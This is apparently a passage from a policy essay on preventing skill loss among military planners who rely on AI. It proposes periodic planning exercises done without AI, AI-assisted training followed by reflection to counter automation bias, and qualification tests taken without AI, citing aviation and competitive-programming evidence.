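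*Regular exercises without the tool* protect experienced officers' skills, an idea aviation has long relied on. American pilots may still fly alone in clear weather after almost two years without flying, but they may not fly on instruments after six months without practice, because instrument flying takes more thinking. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes, as *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts. Airline industry guidelines now recommend regular manual flying. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons also practice regularly without AI, with periodic checks of what they can do without it.

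Planners could start with an exercise every four months, because the pilots in Mengelkoch's study had clearly forgotten a good deal after a gap that long. The pilots may have started forgetting much sooner, and planners may forget at a different rate. The exercise can be small. A four-hour map problem three times a year for 20 planners takes 240 person-hours, or about six weeks of one officer's time. It also prepares the headquarters for a network failure.

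*AI as tutor or opponent* is the only remedy that could give officers more practice than they had before AI. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, wants officers to learn to use AI in simulated planning exercises, followed by compulsory reflection to limit automation bias. The reflection could be as simple as having captains write down before each problem what they expect the enemy to do, then discuss with an instructor afterwards whether they or the model were wrong. This would mainly require the instructor's time. An hour a week for each group of ten captains would be enough to review the two or three problems that surprised them most.

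*Qualification before use* would require officers to show that they can plan without AI before they plan with it. CSET proposes qualifying the people who operate AI tools, but an officer can operate a tool well without being able to plan. The nearest evidence comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) tracks 10,419 users of a practice website from 2018 to 2025. The website did not enforce limits on AI, so two users could submit the same work while only one of them was learning. The paper also examines who qualified for two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI to supplement their practice and screened out those who used it to replace practice. But the programmers chose how to use AI, so other differences between them may explain who qualified.

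The test for a planner might be a half-day problem with a map, an order and no AI, in which the officer produces two courses of action and then repairs one after an assumption fails. Officers from another unit would mark it. Captains who haven't passed could still use AI to format orders and search regulations, so the headquarters wouldn't lose much. They would retake the test every few years because the skill fades. If the army keeps the test equally hard and compares each year's captains with earlier ones, it could see a decline in skill more than a decade before those captains command brigades.
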